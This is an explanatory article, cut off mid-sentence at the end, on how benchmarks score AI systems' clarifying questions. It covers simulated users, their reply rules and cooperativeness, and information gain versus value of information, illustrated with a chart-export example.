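# Simulated users and metrics for evaluating clarifying questions

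## What a score for a clarifying question has to measure

A clarifying question is one that an AI system asks its user, before or during a task, to learn what an incomplete or ambiguous request meant. Search assistants, coding agents and office software all receive such requests, and researchers have built benchmarks to measure how well systems ask about them. In most recent benchmarks, a simulated user answers the questions. The simulated user is a program, now usually a language model, that works from a written description of what the user wants. How useful the resulting scores are depends on what they measure, because a question can be good in one respect and useless in another.

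For example, suppose a user has a chart open and types "Export this chart". The chart is equally likely to be for an email, slides, a web page or a professional print shop. The system can produce an image file or a print file. The table gives the utility of each file, which measures how well it serves the user. A utility of 1 means the file works, and 0 means it fails.

| Where the chart is going | Image file | Print file |
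|---|---|---|
| Email | 1 | 0 |
| Slides | 1 | 0 |
| Web page | 1 | 0 |
| Professional print | 0 | 1 |

"Export this chart" is an underspecified request, meaning it leaves out information needed to do the task as the user wants. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition for software tasks, in which the missing information must prevent an expert from producing a successful solution. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates underspecification from semantic ambiguity, where a request has several valid readings and each leads to a complete answer. The chart request is a borderline case, since one could say that it lacks a destination or that it has four readings. The distinction still matters somewhat in practice. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ambiguous and incomplete versions of the same 48 tasks. Leaving information out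 lowered success more than making it ambiguous did, whether the information concerned the goal, the context or the constraints.

### The evaluation loop

Most tests of clarifying questions with a simulated user follow the same steps, here with the chart:

1. Someone writes a full specification: "Export this chart for a professional print shop."
2. The researchers withhold part of it, which leaves "Export this chart". The full text becomes the hidden specification: the simulated user sees it and the system under test does not.
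3. The system reads the short request and asks a question, or decides not to.
4. The simulated user answers from the hidden specification, under a reply rule that fixes what it may say.
5. The system acts on what it now knows and exports a file.
6. A program or a judge checks the file against the hidden specification. An image file scores 0 here, although it fits everything the system read at the start.

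In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran this loop on 500 real software issues from GitHub, all of which human annotators had already judged complete enough to solve. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a vaguer summary. The coding agent received the summary, while another instance of GPT-4o held the original and answered the agent's questions from it. The repository's own tests then settled whether the agent's code worked. Each model also tried the task with the full issue, and with the summary and no chance to ask. Those two runs supply a ceiling and a floor, so the interesting number is how much of the gap the questions close. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of their full-issue results, Llama 3.1 70B only 54%. (The prompt made asking compulsory in this experiment, so the figures carry no information about whether a model knows when to ask.)

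The full specification has to come first because the score is measured against it, so the team left out issues that were vague to begin with, since nobody had written down their complete versions. When the team compared its summaries with naturally vague issues, it found more code snippets, error messages, outside links and half-finished sentences in the natural ones. The loop therefore tests how a system handles gaps created by a researcher, which differ somewhat from the gaps real users leave.

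Cutting details from a task can also turn it into a clear request for something else, as when the age range is deleted from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34". Pu and colleagues, who use this example, therefore ran agents several times on each shortened task before accepting it. If the agents always failed, the missing detail was critical to the outcome. If they always succeeded, they could evidently infer the detail, and the team labelled the cut benign. If every attempt failed but ended in the same state, a language model judged whether the agents had completed a new task, and the team discarded the cases where they had.

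The chart shows how much the outcome depends on the hidden specification. Suppose a system exports an image whenever it is unsure. If the full request said "for an email", removing that detail does no harm, but if it said "for a professional print shop", the system fails every time. The system sees the same words in both cases. So whether a benchmark scores asking as the right choice depends partly on the mix of hidden specifications its builders chose.

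The check in the last step matters as much. Huang and colleagues score completion (whether the agent finished the work) separately from compliance (whether it respected the constraints). When constraints were vague or absent, completion was only 2.1 percentage points lower than on the fully specified task, but compliance was 73.0 points lower. A benchmark that measured only completion would have shown almost nothing for a clarifying question to fix, and the image file that the print shop cannot use would have received full marks.

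### Recorded answers to fixed questions

Search researchers faced the scoring problem before language models were good enough to simulate users. In *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues (2019) noted that automatically testing a system that writes its own questions would require human answers to every question it might write, which nobody can collect. They instead had the system choose questions from a fixed bank. Their dataset, Qulac, contains 2,639 questions on 198 search topics.

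Each topic has several facets, which are the different needs people may have when they type the same query. For example, two people may type "dinosaur" when only one of them wants books. A crowd worker received a topic, a facet and a single question, and answered as if the facet were their own need. Workers marked a question "No answer" if it required information they did not have. This produced 10,277 question-answer pairs. To score a question, a program adds it and its stored answer to the original query, searches again, and measures how well the new ranking serves the facet.

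The choice of question made a large difference. With the original query and no clarifying question, the top result was relevant 18% of the time. An oracle that knew all the answers and always picked the best question raised this to 38%. Always picking the worst question lowered it to just under 15%.

ClariQ extended the approach. It began as a two-stage competition, described in *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020). Systems first ranked questions from a bank, and the best systems then talked with people, because only a person could answer whatever a system chose to say. *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) reports that the final dataset has 3,304 questions and nearly 1.6 million synthetic conversations of two or three turns, which the team made by combining stored question-answer pairs.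 Only 499 three-turn dialogues involve a human and a machine responding to each other.

Suppose a bank of this kind for the chart has answers to "Is it for your slides?" and "Do you want to email it?", and a system asks "Will a print shop be handling this?" This is the better question by the utilities in the table, but the bank has no answer to return. Comparing its wording with the recorded questions doesn't help either. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) calls text-matching measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a text shares with a reference, unreliable for models that generate clarifying questions. The print question would score poorly because it shares few words with the recorded ones, even though asking about something different is what makes it useful. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem in *An In-depth Investigation of User Response Simulation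 for Conversational Search*: once a system steers a conversation off the recorded path, the dataset offers no reference for evaluating it.

### Live tests and the turn to simulation

*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) describes the difficulties of testing the system with people instead. Recruitment is expensive, and finding enough people from the right population is hard. Participants tire and learn, so every new round of an experiment needs new participants. Even the same person would not behave the same way twice. A team that builds a better system next year therefore cannot simply add it to last year's comparison. Companies can run A/B tests, which show different versions of a live product to real customers. These tests reach far more people, but the experimenter has little control over who takes part, cannot test a prototype, and may leave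 customers with a bad impression of the product.

Clarifying questions make evaluation harder because each one takes the conversation in a different direction, so an answer a person gave to one system may be of no use for scoring another. Sekulić, Aliannejadi and Crestani (2022), in *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation*, call testing with people "tiresome, expensive, and unscalable". Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, make the same complaint about testing chat assistants, and *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) makes it about testing agents.

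In formal terms the step from Qulac to a simulated user is short. Qulac amounts to a lookup table, which takes a topic, a facet and a question from the bank and returns the stored answer. Sekulić and colleagues put a function in its place:

$$a_i = f(cq_i \mid in, q, H)$$

Here $cq_i$ is the system's current question, $in$ is the user's information need (in effect the hidden specification), $q$ is the opening query and $H$ is the list of earlier questions and answers. The function accepts any question in any wording, and its answer can depend on what came before. Researchers can rerun it on every new system with the same hidden specifications and little effort. None of this ensures that the answers resemble a person's. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) recommends simulators for fast, repeatable comparisons but says that claims about real users need evidence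 from people.

It is possible to do without a user of any kind. In *AM-Bench* nobody replies to the agents' questions, and Huang and colleagues estimate what a reply would have been worth. Let $J$ be 1 if a run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Let $C$ be 1 if the agent asked for clarification at least once in that run, and let $F$ be the same system's success rate on the same task with the full specification. Then

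$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1-C)\,J + C\,F,$$

and the estimated gain is the average of $J^{\text{clar}} - J$. A run without a question keeps its own result, and a run with one receives the full-information rate. This keeps the habits of any particular simulator out of the comparison. But the formula assumes, as the team acknowledges, that asking restores everything that was missing. On the chart, "Is it for your slides?" would earn exactly as much credit as "Is it for a print shop?". The method can estimate what asking might be worth at best, and it cannot tell a good question from a poor one.

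### Four things a score may track

A score may measure what information the answer gives the system, whether the outcome improves, whether the user can answer, and how much effort answering takes. These measures often agree, but they diverge quickly on the chart.

The same two yes-or-no questions each pick out one of four equally likely destinations, so on average their answers are equally informative. Only the print question changes what the system should do. The system's best guess is an image whether the user says yes or no to slides, so a user who needs a print file gets the wrong one, just as if the system had never asked. Asking "Email, slides, web page or print shop?" gives the system more information than the print question does, but the user ends up with the same file. A measure of information gain, the reduction in the system's uncertainty, would rank the four-way question above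 the print question, while a measure of outcomes would score the two equally.

Suppose the system asks whether the colours should be CMYK or RGB. Print shops generally use CMYK, which describes mixtures of four inks, and screens use RGB. A user who knows this can settle the choice of file in one word, but many people who want a chart printed don't know it. For this reason, *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) treats relevance to the task and answerability as separate properties. One of its examples, "What is the internal state of the cache manager?", may request useful information that a typical user cannot supply. Anyone can answer "Can you provide more details?", but the answer gives the system little it can use.

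A simulated user adds a complication because it can answer only from its specification. Wang and colleagues found a case in Qulac where the specified need was to find cheat codes for PlayStation 2 games. When asked what types of game the user liked, the crowd worker wrote "Role playing." Nothing in the specification supports that answer, so a simulator that sticks to it would have to decline a question that a person found easy.

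The burden on the user is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a simulated user never gets bored. The system could present the chart's owner with a form covering destination, pixel size, resolution, background colour and deadline. Only one line of the form would matter, so it would take the owner a few minutes to get the same file that a one-word answer would have produced. Pu and colleagues write that asking an agent's supervisor for help interrupts the supervisor, delays work until a reply arrives, and reduces trust when questions pile up.

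Their results show that models can benefit equally from asking questions but differ widely in how many they ask. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, they counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Being able to ask questions raised the success rates of both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2 asked far more questions, so its gain per question was only 0.07 points, compared with 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This measure is crude because it counts a one-word reply the same as a long explanation, but it captures a difference between the models that the gain in success rate misses.

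*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya et al.) estimates how much information an agent gains from a conversation by turning the agent's knowledge before and after it into numerical vectors and measuring the distance between them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 scored almost the same, 0.136 and 0.135, but Sonnet resolved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%. Much of that gap is probably due to coding skill, which no clarifying question could have supplied. Haiku is the weaker programmer to begin with, and relative to its own score with the full issue, it did about as well as Sonnet. These results therefore need careful reading as evidence that information and outcome diverge. A raw success rate measures the whole system, so a researcher who wants to grade the questions has to compare each system's score with its own score when given the full issue.

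## How simulated users are built and what they are told to answer

The same clarifying question can score differently with two simulated users, even when both have the same hidden specification. For example, if a system asks whether a chart is for slides, one may reply "No" and the other "No, it's for a print shop", leading the system to export a different file in each case. Such differences come from three design choices: what the simulated user knows, which reply rule it follows, and when it stops answering.

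The function that Sekulić and colleagues put in place of Qulac's lookup table returns only answers. Balog and Zhai give a more general one, which returns whatever the user does next:

$$\pi : (T, U, S, H) \mapsto a$$

Here $T$ is the task (in these tests, the hidden specification), $U$ is information about the user (age, preferences, technical skill), $S$ is the system, and $H$ is again the history. The action $a$ is a reply or a decision to stop. Most of the simulators below leave $U$ empty. They have a task but no job, habits or taste in colours, which matters when a system asks about any of these.

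Balog and Zhai also argue that ordinary test collections already contain an implicit simulated user. Some standard search scores, for example, assume a person who can always recognise a relevant document in a list. One can also read Qulac's lookup table as a simulated user that is limited to one facet, repeats what a crowd worker wrote, and stops after one question.

### From selected answers to generated ones

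Wang and colleagues note that a short list of hand-written rules often produces a realistic simulated user in closed domains such as product recommendation. Open-ended search is harder to simulate because a question can be about anything. CoSearcher, which Salle and colleagues built in 2021, limits the search system to guessing what the user wants and asking whether the guess is right. The simulator checks whether the guess fits the simulated user's information need, then picks a suitable reply from answers that people had already written.

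CoSearcher also introduced two settings that later designs kept: *patience*, which is how long the simulated user keeps answering, and *cooperativeness*, which is whether it adds anything to a minimal yes or no. Wang and colleagues illustrate cooperativeness with a user who types "Tell me about defender" and wants an anti-spyware program of that name. If the system asks about a television series, an uncooperative user replies "No," while a cooperative one replies "No, I am looking for a software named Defender."

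People wrote CoSearcher's replies, so the simulator can go wrong only by picking the wrong one, but the range of replies is narrow. Wang and colleagues sorted the questions in Qulac's training data by the answer people gave and found that 57.9% got a no, 18.3% a yes, 20.3% an open answer, and 3.6% a reply that expressed uncertainty or called the question irrelevant. A yes-or-no simulator therefore can't handle about a quarter of the questions. In the chart example, it could answer "Is it for your slides?" but not "Where is the chart going?".

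USi, the 2022 simulator from Sekulić and colleagues, writes its own answers. The team took GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained it on sequences made of an information need, a query, a clarifying question and the answer a person gave. The model also had to tell the real answer from a distractor. Where the real answer began with "Yes", the team tried to pick a distractor that began with "No", so the model could succeed only by connecting the answer to the need. The result responds to its specification as intended. Faced with the query "How to cure angular cheilitis" and a question about whether the user wants a definition, USi says it wants treatment under one specification and home remedies under another. (Both replies go beyond a plain "no", so USi has also learned to be fairly cooperative.)

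To compare USi with people, the team showed crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question, one from USi and one from a person. Two workers judged each of 230 pairs for naturalness, and two judged each of 230 pairs for usefulness, meaning that the answer fits the need and steers the conversation towards it. A side won a pair only if both workers chose it. People won on naturalness by 38% to 17%, a significant difference. On usefulness the result was 27% to 22%, which was not significant. (The paper's table gives these figures, while its text gives 32% and 23%.)

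Sekulić and colleagues count the many ties in USi's favour, but a tie here means that the two workers disagreed. If both had tossed coins, each side would have won a quarter of the pairs and half would have been ties. The usefulness result is very close to that, with wins of 22% and 27% and 51% ties. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish between USi's answers being as useful as people's and the workers being unable to tell which answer was more useful.

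The team also evaluated the answers with the search test that Qulac introduced. On nDCG@20, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant documents near the top of the first twenty results, the query alone scored 0.085. Adding USi's answers raised the score to 0.113, and adding human answers raised it to 0.115. The simulator was about as good as a person by this measure, but search results are a poor test of whether a simulator behaves like a person.

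USi did less well in longer conversations. Sekulić and colleagues collected 500 normal dialogues of up to three questions and 500 more in which the system asked something repetitive or off-topic. People who were asked a bad question tended to repeat their previous answer. USi learned some of this behaviour and could reply "I already told you what I'm looking for". But bad questions also tended to make it drift off topic and give answers that no longer fitted its information need.

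### Prompted simulators and patience

*Exploiting Simulated User Feedback for Conversational Search* (Owoicho, Sekulić and colleagues, 2023) describes ConvSim, a simulated user that needs no training. It uses a GPT-3 model prompted with a description of the task, the information need, sample transcripts and the conversation so far. ConvSim answers clarifying questions and also responds to the system's results, thanking the system if they meet the need and complaining or asking a follow-up question if they don't.

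The benchmark used for ConvSim had no written information needs, so two annotators described each one in a sentence. They drew on several sources, including the benchmark's model responses. ConvSim therefore works from a description written by someone who had seen a good answer, whereas a person starting a search usually hasn't.

Patience in ConvSim is a whole number $p$ that falls by one after each turn in which the simulator has to give feedback. The conversation ends when $p$ reaches 0 or the system has met the user's need. The starting value of $p$ can greatly affect the result. With three rounds of feedback on its results, one search system improved its ranking score by 35% over no feedback, and from the sixth round it scored higher than a system that received queries rewritten by hand. Owoicho and colleagues call eight or more rounds unrealistic. A one-word confirmation also lowers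 $p$ by as much as a reply that takes thought.

ConvSim's answers went through the same kind of pairwise test as USi's. The table shows how each simulator did against people.

| Simulator and measure | Simulator preferred | Person preferred | Workers split |
|---|---|---|---|
| USi, one question, naturalness | 17% | 38% | 45% |
| USi, one question, usefulness | 22% | 27% | 51% |
| ConvSim, one question, naturalness | 36% | 25% | 39% |
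| ConvSim, one question, usefulness | 36% | 20% | 44% |
| ConvSim, several questions, naturalness | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| ConvSim, several questions, usefulness | 26% | 16% | 58% |

ConvSim easily beat USi in a direct comparison, most of all on usefulness over several questions (62% to 12%). Its only significant win against people was on usefulness with a single question. Owoicho and colleagues suspect that the crowd workers sometimes answered reluctantly and briefly, for instance with a bare "no". They are probably right, but if real users also answer this way, a simulator that gives more helpful answers is unrealistic and makes the system under test look better than it is.

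In a separate check, ConvSim's negative feedback tracked poor retrieval results, even though ConvSim received only the system's response and the information need, not the retrieval scores. Turns that got positive feedback had an average nDCG@3 (the same ranking score over the top three results) of 0.449, compared with 0.161 for turns that got negative feedback.

### Predicting the kind of answer first

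A simulator that writes fluent answers can still say "no" when it should say "yes". Wang and colleagues trained a small model called T5 to answer from a written need, much as USi does, and then read its worst answers by hand. They took the 360 that had the least wording in common with the human answer, 27.9% of the set, and sorted them by what had gone wrong:

- 122 were the wrong type of answer. A user who wanted websites for antique appraisals said "No" when the system asked whether they needed an antique appraised.
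- 112 differed from the human answer only in how much they volunteered.
- 50 were valid answers in other words.
- 37 called for information that the written need did not contain, as in the PlayStation case.
- 21 came from poor questions or poor human answers, and 15 failed for various other reasons.

So at least 45% of these supposedly bad answers were fine. Word overlap is evidently as weak a test for simulated answers as it is for generated questions.

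The team's own simulator first uses a classifier to predict whether the answer will be yes, no, open or irrelevant. A second model, which other researchers had trained on twenty question-answering datasets, then writes the reply. The reply must begin with "yes" or "no" if that is the predicted type, and with "I don't know" if the type is irrelevant. Open answers may begin in any way. In a repeat of the manual analysis, about 38 of 323 low-scoring answers (11.8%) were of the wrong type, compared with 122 in the earlier analysis.

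The gain was smaller on the whole test set. The team scored answer types with F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and reaches 100 when every type matches the human one. On Qulac, T5 scored 34.1, the two-step simulator 43.3, and GPT-4, with no training for the task, 46.9, so all three were far from matching the types of answer people gave.

Wang and colleagues found that workers in the human data varied in cooperativeness, seemingly at random. Even with the same need or the same question, some wrote only "No" and others explained themselves. The researchers therefore split the data, treating answers of fewer than three words as uncooperative, and trained a separate simulator on each part. After this change, the share of T5's low-scoring answers that failed because of a mismatch in cooperativeness fell from 31.1% to 2.4%.

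Once cooperativeness is a setting, someone has to choose it, and on the chart the choice fixes what a question is worth. Suppose the system asks "Is it for your slides?" and exports an image whenever it remains unsure. If a fraction $c$ of users volunteer the true destination and the rest just say yes or no, the average utility over the four destinations is

$$0.75 + 0.25\,c.$$

If no users are cooperative, asking the question doesn't improve the score, because the system could have scored 0.75 without asking. If all users are cooperative, the question scores 1, the same as the print-shop question.

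Prompted models have a default level of cooperativeness that nobody chose. In the study by Wang and colleagues, human answers averaged 8.05 words, while those from Flan, an openly available model, averaged 1.47. None of the 100 GPT-4 replies they sampled was a yes or no without an explanation. Llama 2 sometimes failed to stay in the role of the user. When asked whether the user wanted a definition of diversity, it supplied one. A benchmark that replaces one model with another may therefore change how its simulated users behave, even if the prompt stays the same.

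### Reply rules side by side

A trained simulator absorbs its reply rule from data, but a prompted one can receive the rule in words. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ASKTOACT*, use one of the most explicit. Their study concerns systems that carry out requests by calling software tools, such as one that books a car or places a video call. The team deletes details from complete requests and measures how many of them a system recovers by asking. A language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, plays the user from the complete request. Its prompt lists three cases to consider in order, and only the first that fits may apply:

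1. If the system asks for several pieces of information at once, say so, ask for one question at a time, and reveal nothing.
2. If the request does not contain the answer, say "I do not know" and reveal nothing.
3. Otherwise give the answer, taken unaltered from the request, with no added context.

The first rule matches the prompt for the systems under test, which tells them to ask one question at a time. The benchmark therefore partly measures whether a system follows that instruction. For the stopping rule, Zhang and colleagues state a cap of five rounds, but it is unclear how they applied it, because their results list averages above five for several systems and 12.06 for one.

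The hardest of the study's three levels gives the simulated user a personality. The user may be cold, reluctant, easily irritated, enthusiastic, sceptical or a joker who first gives a false name and then corrects it. At the second level, which has no personalities, LLaMA3-8B recovered 86.0% of the missing details and GPT-4 recovered 70.6%. With personalities, GPT-4 did better, recovering 83.3% to LLaMA3-8B's 70.8%. The study reports no margins of error, so some of the change may be noise. Still, a ranking that reverses when the user's manner changes is weak evidence that one system is better at asking questions.

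Other simulators use other rules. Some call a question irrelevant if it has nothing to do with their need, and many, like GPT-4 above, volunteer details that nobody asked for. (At the strict end is a simulator that answers only questions matching a reference question written in advance.) To see what the rules do to a score, take the hidden specification "Export this chart for a professional print shop" and put three questions to it:

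- **Broad:** "Can you provide more details?"
- **Narrow:** "Is it for a print shop?"
- **Compound:** "Where is it going, and should the background be white?"

The specification does not include the background. The system asks one question, then exports a print file if the reply mentions the print shop and an image otherwise. The table shows the reply under one reasonable reading of each rule and the utility of the exported file.

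| Reply rule | Broad | Narrow | Compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only what was asked | "I want to export this chart." 0 | "Yes." 1 | "To a professional print shop." 1 |
| The same, but refuse several questions at once | "I want to export this chart." 0 | "Yes." 1 | "Please ask one question at a time." 0 |
| Say "I do not know" unless the specification holds a full answer | "It's for a professional print shop." 1 | "Yes." 1 | "I do not know." 0 |
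| Call irrelevant whatever names no detail in the specification | "That isn't relevant." 0 | "Yes." 1 | "To a professional print shop. The background isn't relevant." 1 |
| Volunteer extra detail | "It's for a professional print shop." 1 | "Yes, a professional one." 1 | "To a professional print shop. I have no other requirements." 1 |

The narrow question does well under every rule because it happens to ask about the one detail that matters. The compound question beats the broad one under the first and fourth rules, loses to it under the third, and ties with it under the second and fifth. The questions and the user's need are the same under every rule, so a benchmark that presented any one of these rankings as a measure of question quality would also be measuring the effect of its reply rule.

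The effect would look smaller in a full benchmark because an image is the right file for three of the four destinations. Averaged over all four, each 0 in the table becomes 0.75 and each 1 stays at 1. The effect also depends on how many questions the simulator will answer. If it refuses the compound question but will answer a second one, the system needs an extra turn, but if it stops after a single question, the system fails to produce the print file.

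The rules also leave much to the judgment of the model that applies them, such as whether "Email, slides, web page or print shop?" is one question or four, and whether "Can you provide more details?" asks for the destination. Two models given the same prompt could therefore produce different rows of the table.

The system should also respond differently to "I do not know" and "That isn't relevant". If the chart's owner doesn't know whether the file should be CMYK, the colours may still matter, and the system should ask something easier. If the owner says the colours are irrelevant, the system should drop the subject. The two-step simulator from Wang and colleagues groups both replies into one type and begins them all with "I don't know", so its answers cannot show whether a question was too hard or irrelevant.

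### Talkative and strict simulators

A simulator that reveals more than it was asked raises the scores of vague or badly aimed questions. If it answers "Is it for your slides?" with "No, it's for the print shop," the question scores as well as the best one available, even though the simulator volunteered the useful detail.

Wang and colleagues measured an extreme version. Their "copy-intent" simulator ignores the question and recites its information need every time. The search test on Qulac gave these results:

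| Reply added to the query | Top result relevant |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0% |
| Human answer | 25.9% |
| GPT-4 | 27.3% |
| Two-step simulator | 27.7% |
| Copy-intent | 28.3% |

The simulator that ignores the clarifying question improved search results the most, and the two that use the question also improved them more than the answers of the people they were meant to imitate. Matching or exceeding the improvement from human answers is therefore weak evidence that a simulator behaves like a person. Splitting the data by cooperativeness lowered the two-step simulator's result to 26.5%, which is closer to the human figure.

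Whether human raters notice oversharing depends on their instructions. Crowd workers rated copy-intent higher than the two-step simulator on relevance (4.64 vs. 4.35 on a scale of 1 to 5) but lower on naturalness (3.57 vs. 4.30). Wang and colleagues had defined a natural answer as one that, among other things, gives no information beyond what the question asks for. The studies of USi and ConvSim defined naturalness as fluent language that a person probably wrote, so a fluent answer that overshares can still be rated as natural.

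GPT-4 showed a subtler form of the fault. One simulated user wanted the sports section of a Milwaukee newspaper, and the system asked which medium they would prefer the newspaper in. The person in the dataset replied "I don't understand," but GPT-4 answered that a physical or digital format would be fine. Wang and colleagues warn that a search system trained on such replies could learn that the quality of its questions does not matter, since every question gets a good answer.

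A strict simulator makes the opposite mistake and marks a good question as useless. Suppose the print shop will use coloured paper, so the chart needs a white background printed behind it. The chart's owner knows this, but the specification doesn't mention it. The owner could immediately answer "Should the background be white?", but a simulator that follows the rule from Zhang and colleagues must say "I do not know", so the question scores no better than an irrelevant one.

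Wang and colleagues found that 37 of the answers they examined (10.3%) needed information outside the written need, which suggests that such gaps are fairly common. This figure can't be used to estimate how often good questions go unrewarded, because the team looked only at low-scoring answers and some of the questions may have been pointless.

A strict simulated user can also wrongly withhold an answer that its specification contains. In an example training dialogue from the study by Zhang and colleagues, the user wants the latest news, and the hidden topic is technology. When the system asks what the user is interested in, the user claims not to have the information, and says "technology" only after the system asks for the topic of the news. The dialogue is meant to teach the system that its first question was imprecise, but most people would probably have answered it.

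### Auditing the answers

An audit can detect a simulator that talks too much. The auditor, who may be a person or another language model, checks a sample of replies against the question and the hidden specification. A detail is a leak if it is in the specification but the question didn't ask for it, and an invention if it isn't in the specification, like the newspaper reader's indifference to format. When the simulator refuses to answer, the auditor checks that the answer really was missing from the specification, which would catch the mistaken refusal in the news dialogue.

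The auditor must decide beforehand how to treat broad questions. If "Can you provide more details?" counts as asking for everything, a simulator can recite its whole specification and pass. The auditor can instead count every detail that the question did not name, which shows how much of the useful information the simulator volunteered. A simpler check is to send the simulator deliberately useless questions, such as the one about slides, and see whether the system's final score rises, which it should not if the simulator answers only what was asked.

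The same audit passes the strict simulator on the background question. The simulator replied "I do not know", which the audit accepts because the specification doesn't mention the background and the reply revealed nothing it should have withheld. The mistake is in the specification, which the audit uses as its standard, so a simulator could score 100% and still fail to answer many questions that a real owner would have been glad to get.

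Finding that fault requires people with needs of their own. A researcher could ask them the same questions and count how often they answer where the simulator refuses. For a rough comparison, crowd workers gave uncertain or dismissive replies to only 3.6% of the questions in Qulac's training data. A simulator that refuses a third of all questions would look suspicious. But people wrote Qulac's questions, and a system under test may ask worse ones. The workers also sometimes made up a preference when they had been given none, as the one who wrote "Role playing" did.

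Letting the simulator invent an answer would not correct the score either. If it replied that the background should be white, the system would export the right file for the coloured paper, but the program that checks the file uses the same incomplete specification and would give no credit for the background.

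## Expected information gain and the value of the answer

An audit can show that a simulated user answered properly, but not whether the question was worth asking. Researchers usually measure a question's worth in one of two ways. Expected information gain is how much the answer will reduce the system's uncertainty about what the user wants, on average. Value of information is how much the answer will improve the result, on average. A system can calculate both before it asks anything, and the chart shows that different questions score highest on the two measures.

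### Counting bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. If $\Theta$ is the user's unknown intent, $\theta$ is one possible intent and $p(\theta)$ is the probability the system gives it, then the entropy is

$$H(\Theta) = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\,\log_2 p(\theta).$$

With a base-2 logarithm, entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. The chart has four equally likely destinations, so its entropy is 2 bits. Once only one destination is possible, the entropy is 0.

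The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(\Theta) - \sum_{a} p(a \mid q)\,H(\Theta \mid q, a).$$

Here $a$ is a possible answer, $p(a \mid q)$ is the probability of getting it, and $H(\Theta \mid q, a)$ is the entropy that remains afterwards.

The first of two questions about the chart, Question A, is "Will it be published outside your team?" Suppose emails and slides stay inside the team, while web pages and printed copies go outside. Either answer leaves two possible destinations, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

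Question B is "Is it for professional printing?" A quarter of the time the answer is yes and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise three destinations remain, which is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. The gain is

$$2 - (0.25 \times 0 + 0.75 \times 1.58) = 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

No yes-or-no question can gain more than 1 bit, so by this measure A is as good as such a question can be.

### What the answer is worth

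Value of information also takes account of what the system will do with the answer. If $x$ is an action and $U(x,\theta)$ is its utility for a user with intent $\theta$, then

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_{a} p(a \mid q)\,\max_{x} \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid q, a)\,U(x,\theta) \;-\; \max_{x} \sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\,U(x,\theta).$$

The first term is the average result if the system hears the answer and then takes the best action. The second is the result if it takes the best action without asking.

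If the system doesn't ask a question, it should export an image, which has an expected utility of 0.75. If it asks A and the answer is no, the chart is for email or slides, and an image is certain to work. If the answer is yes, the chart is for a web page or a print shop, and either file works half the time. The expected utility after asking A is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, the same as without asking. If the system asks B, it always learns which file to export, so the expected utility is 1.

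| Question | Information gain | Expected utility after the answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 0 bits | 0.75 | 0 |
| A: "Will it be published outside your team?" | 1 bit | 0.75 | 0 |
| B: "Is it for professional printing?" | 0.81 bits | 1 | 0.25 |
| "Is it for your slides?" (yes or no only) | 0.81 bits | 0.75 | 0 |
| "Email, slides, web page or print shop?" | 2 bits | 1 | 0.25 |

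So the more informative of the two questions has no value, because neither answer gives the system a reason to prefer a different file. Information gain counts every distinction between destinations equally, but the utilities depend on only one of those distinctions.

The value can't be negative if the system's probabilities are right and it makes the best use of the answer, since it could always ignore the answer and export the image anyway. A question that gives the system no information about the intent has no value, and some informative questions have no value either, as A shows.

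*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) derives one special case in which the two measures are equal. Suppose the system only states how likely each intent is, instead of exporting a file, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true intent. Its expected reward is then the negative of the entropy, so an answer raises the expected reward by exactly the information it brings.

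Information gain is also a reasonable guide when every intent needs its own action and the system can ask several questions. Suppose each of the four destinations needed a different file. The system would have a 0.25 chance of picking the right one without asking, and a 0.5 chance after either A or B. With a second well-chosen yes-or-no question, the chance would rise to 1 if the system had started with A, but only to 0.75 if it had started with B. The extra information from A therefore helps only when the system can ask a second question.

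This also shows a limit of calculating value one question at a time. With the original two files, a system could ask A and then ask B only if the answer to A was yes. That plan always leads to the right file, even though A has zero value on its own. It takes 1.5 questions on average, so starting with B is still better. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own agent, which looks one question ahead.

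### How language models supply the numbers

A working system has to estimate the destinations, probabilities and utilities that were given in the chart example. Methods for doing this differ mainly in where they get the possible intents and answers.

Expected information gain is easiest to calculate when the possible targets form a closed list. Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024), in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, studied twenty questions, a game in which one player asks yes-or-no questions to identify an item that the other has in mind. In training, the asker saw eight items, which the calculation treated as equally likely. Llama 2-Chat 7B played both roles and also predicted the answer to each question for every item. The counts of yeses and noes then determine the expected information gain, which is 1 bit for a question that splits the items four and four and 0.54 bits for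 one that separates a single item from the other seven.

Chi, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *CLARINET*, worked with people's real requests for help finding a book they half remembered. A search model gives each book in a database a probability. To estimate the information gain of a question, a small language model predicts the answer for each candidate book, along with its probability. The calculation uses a rearranged version of the formula:

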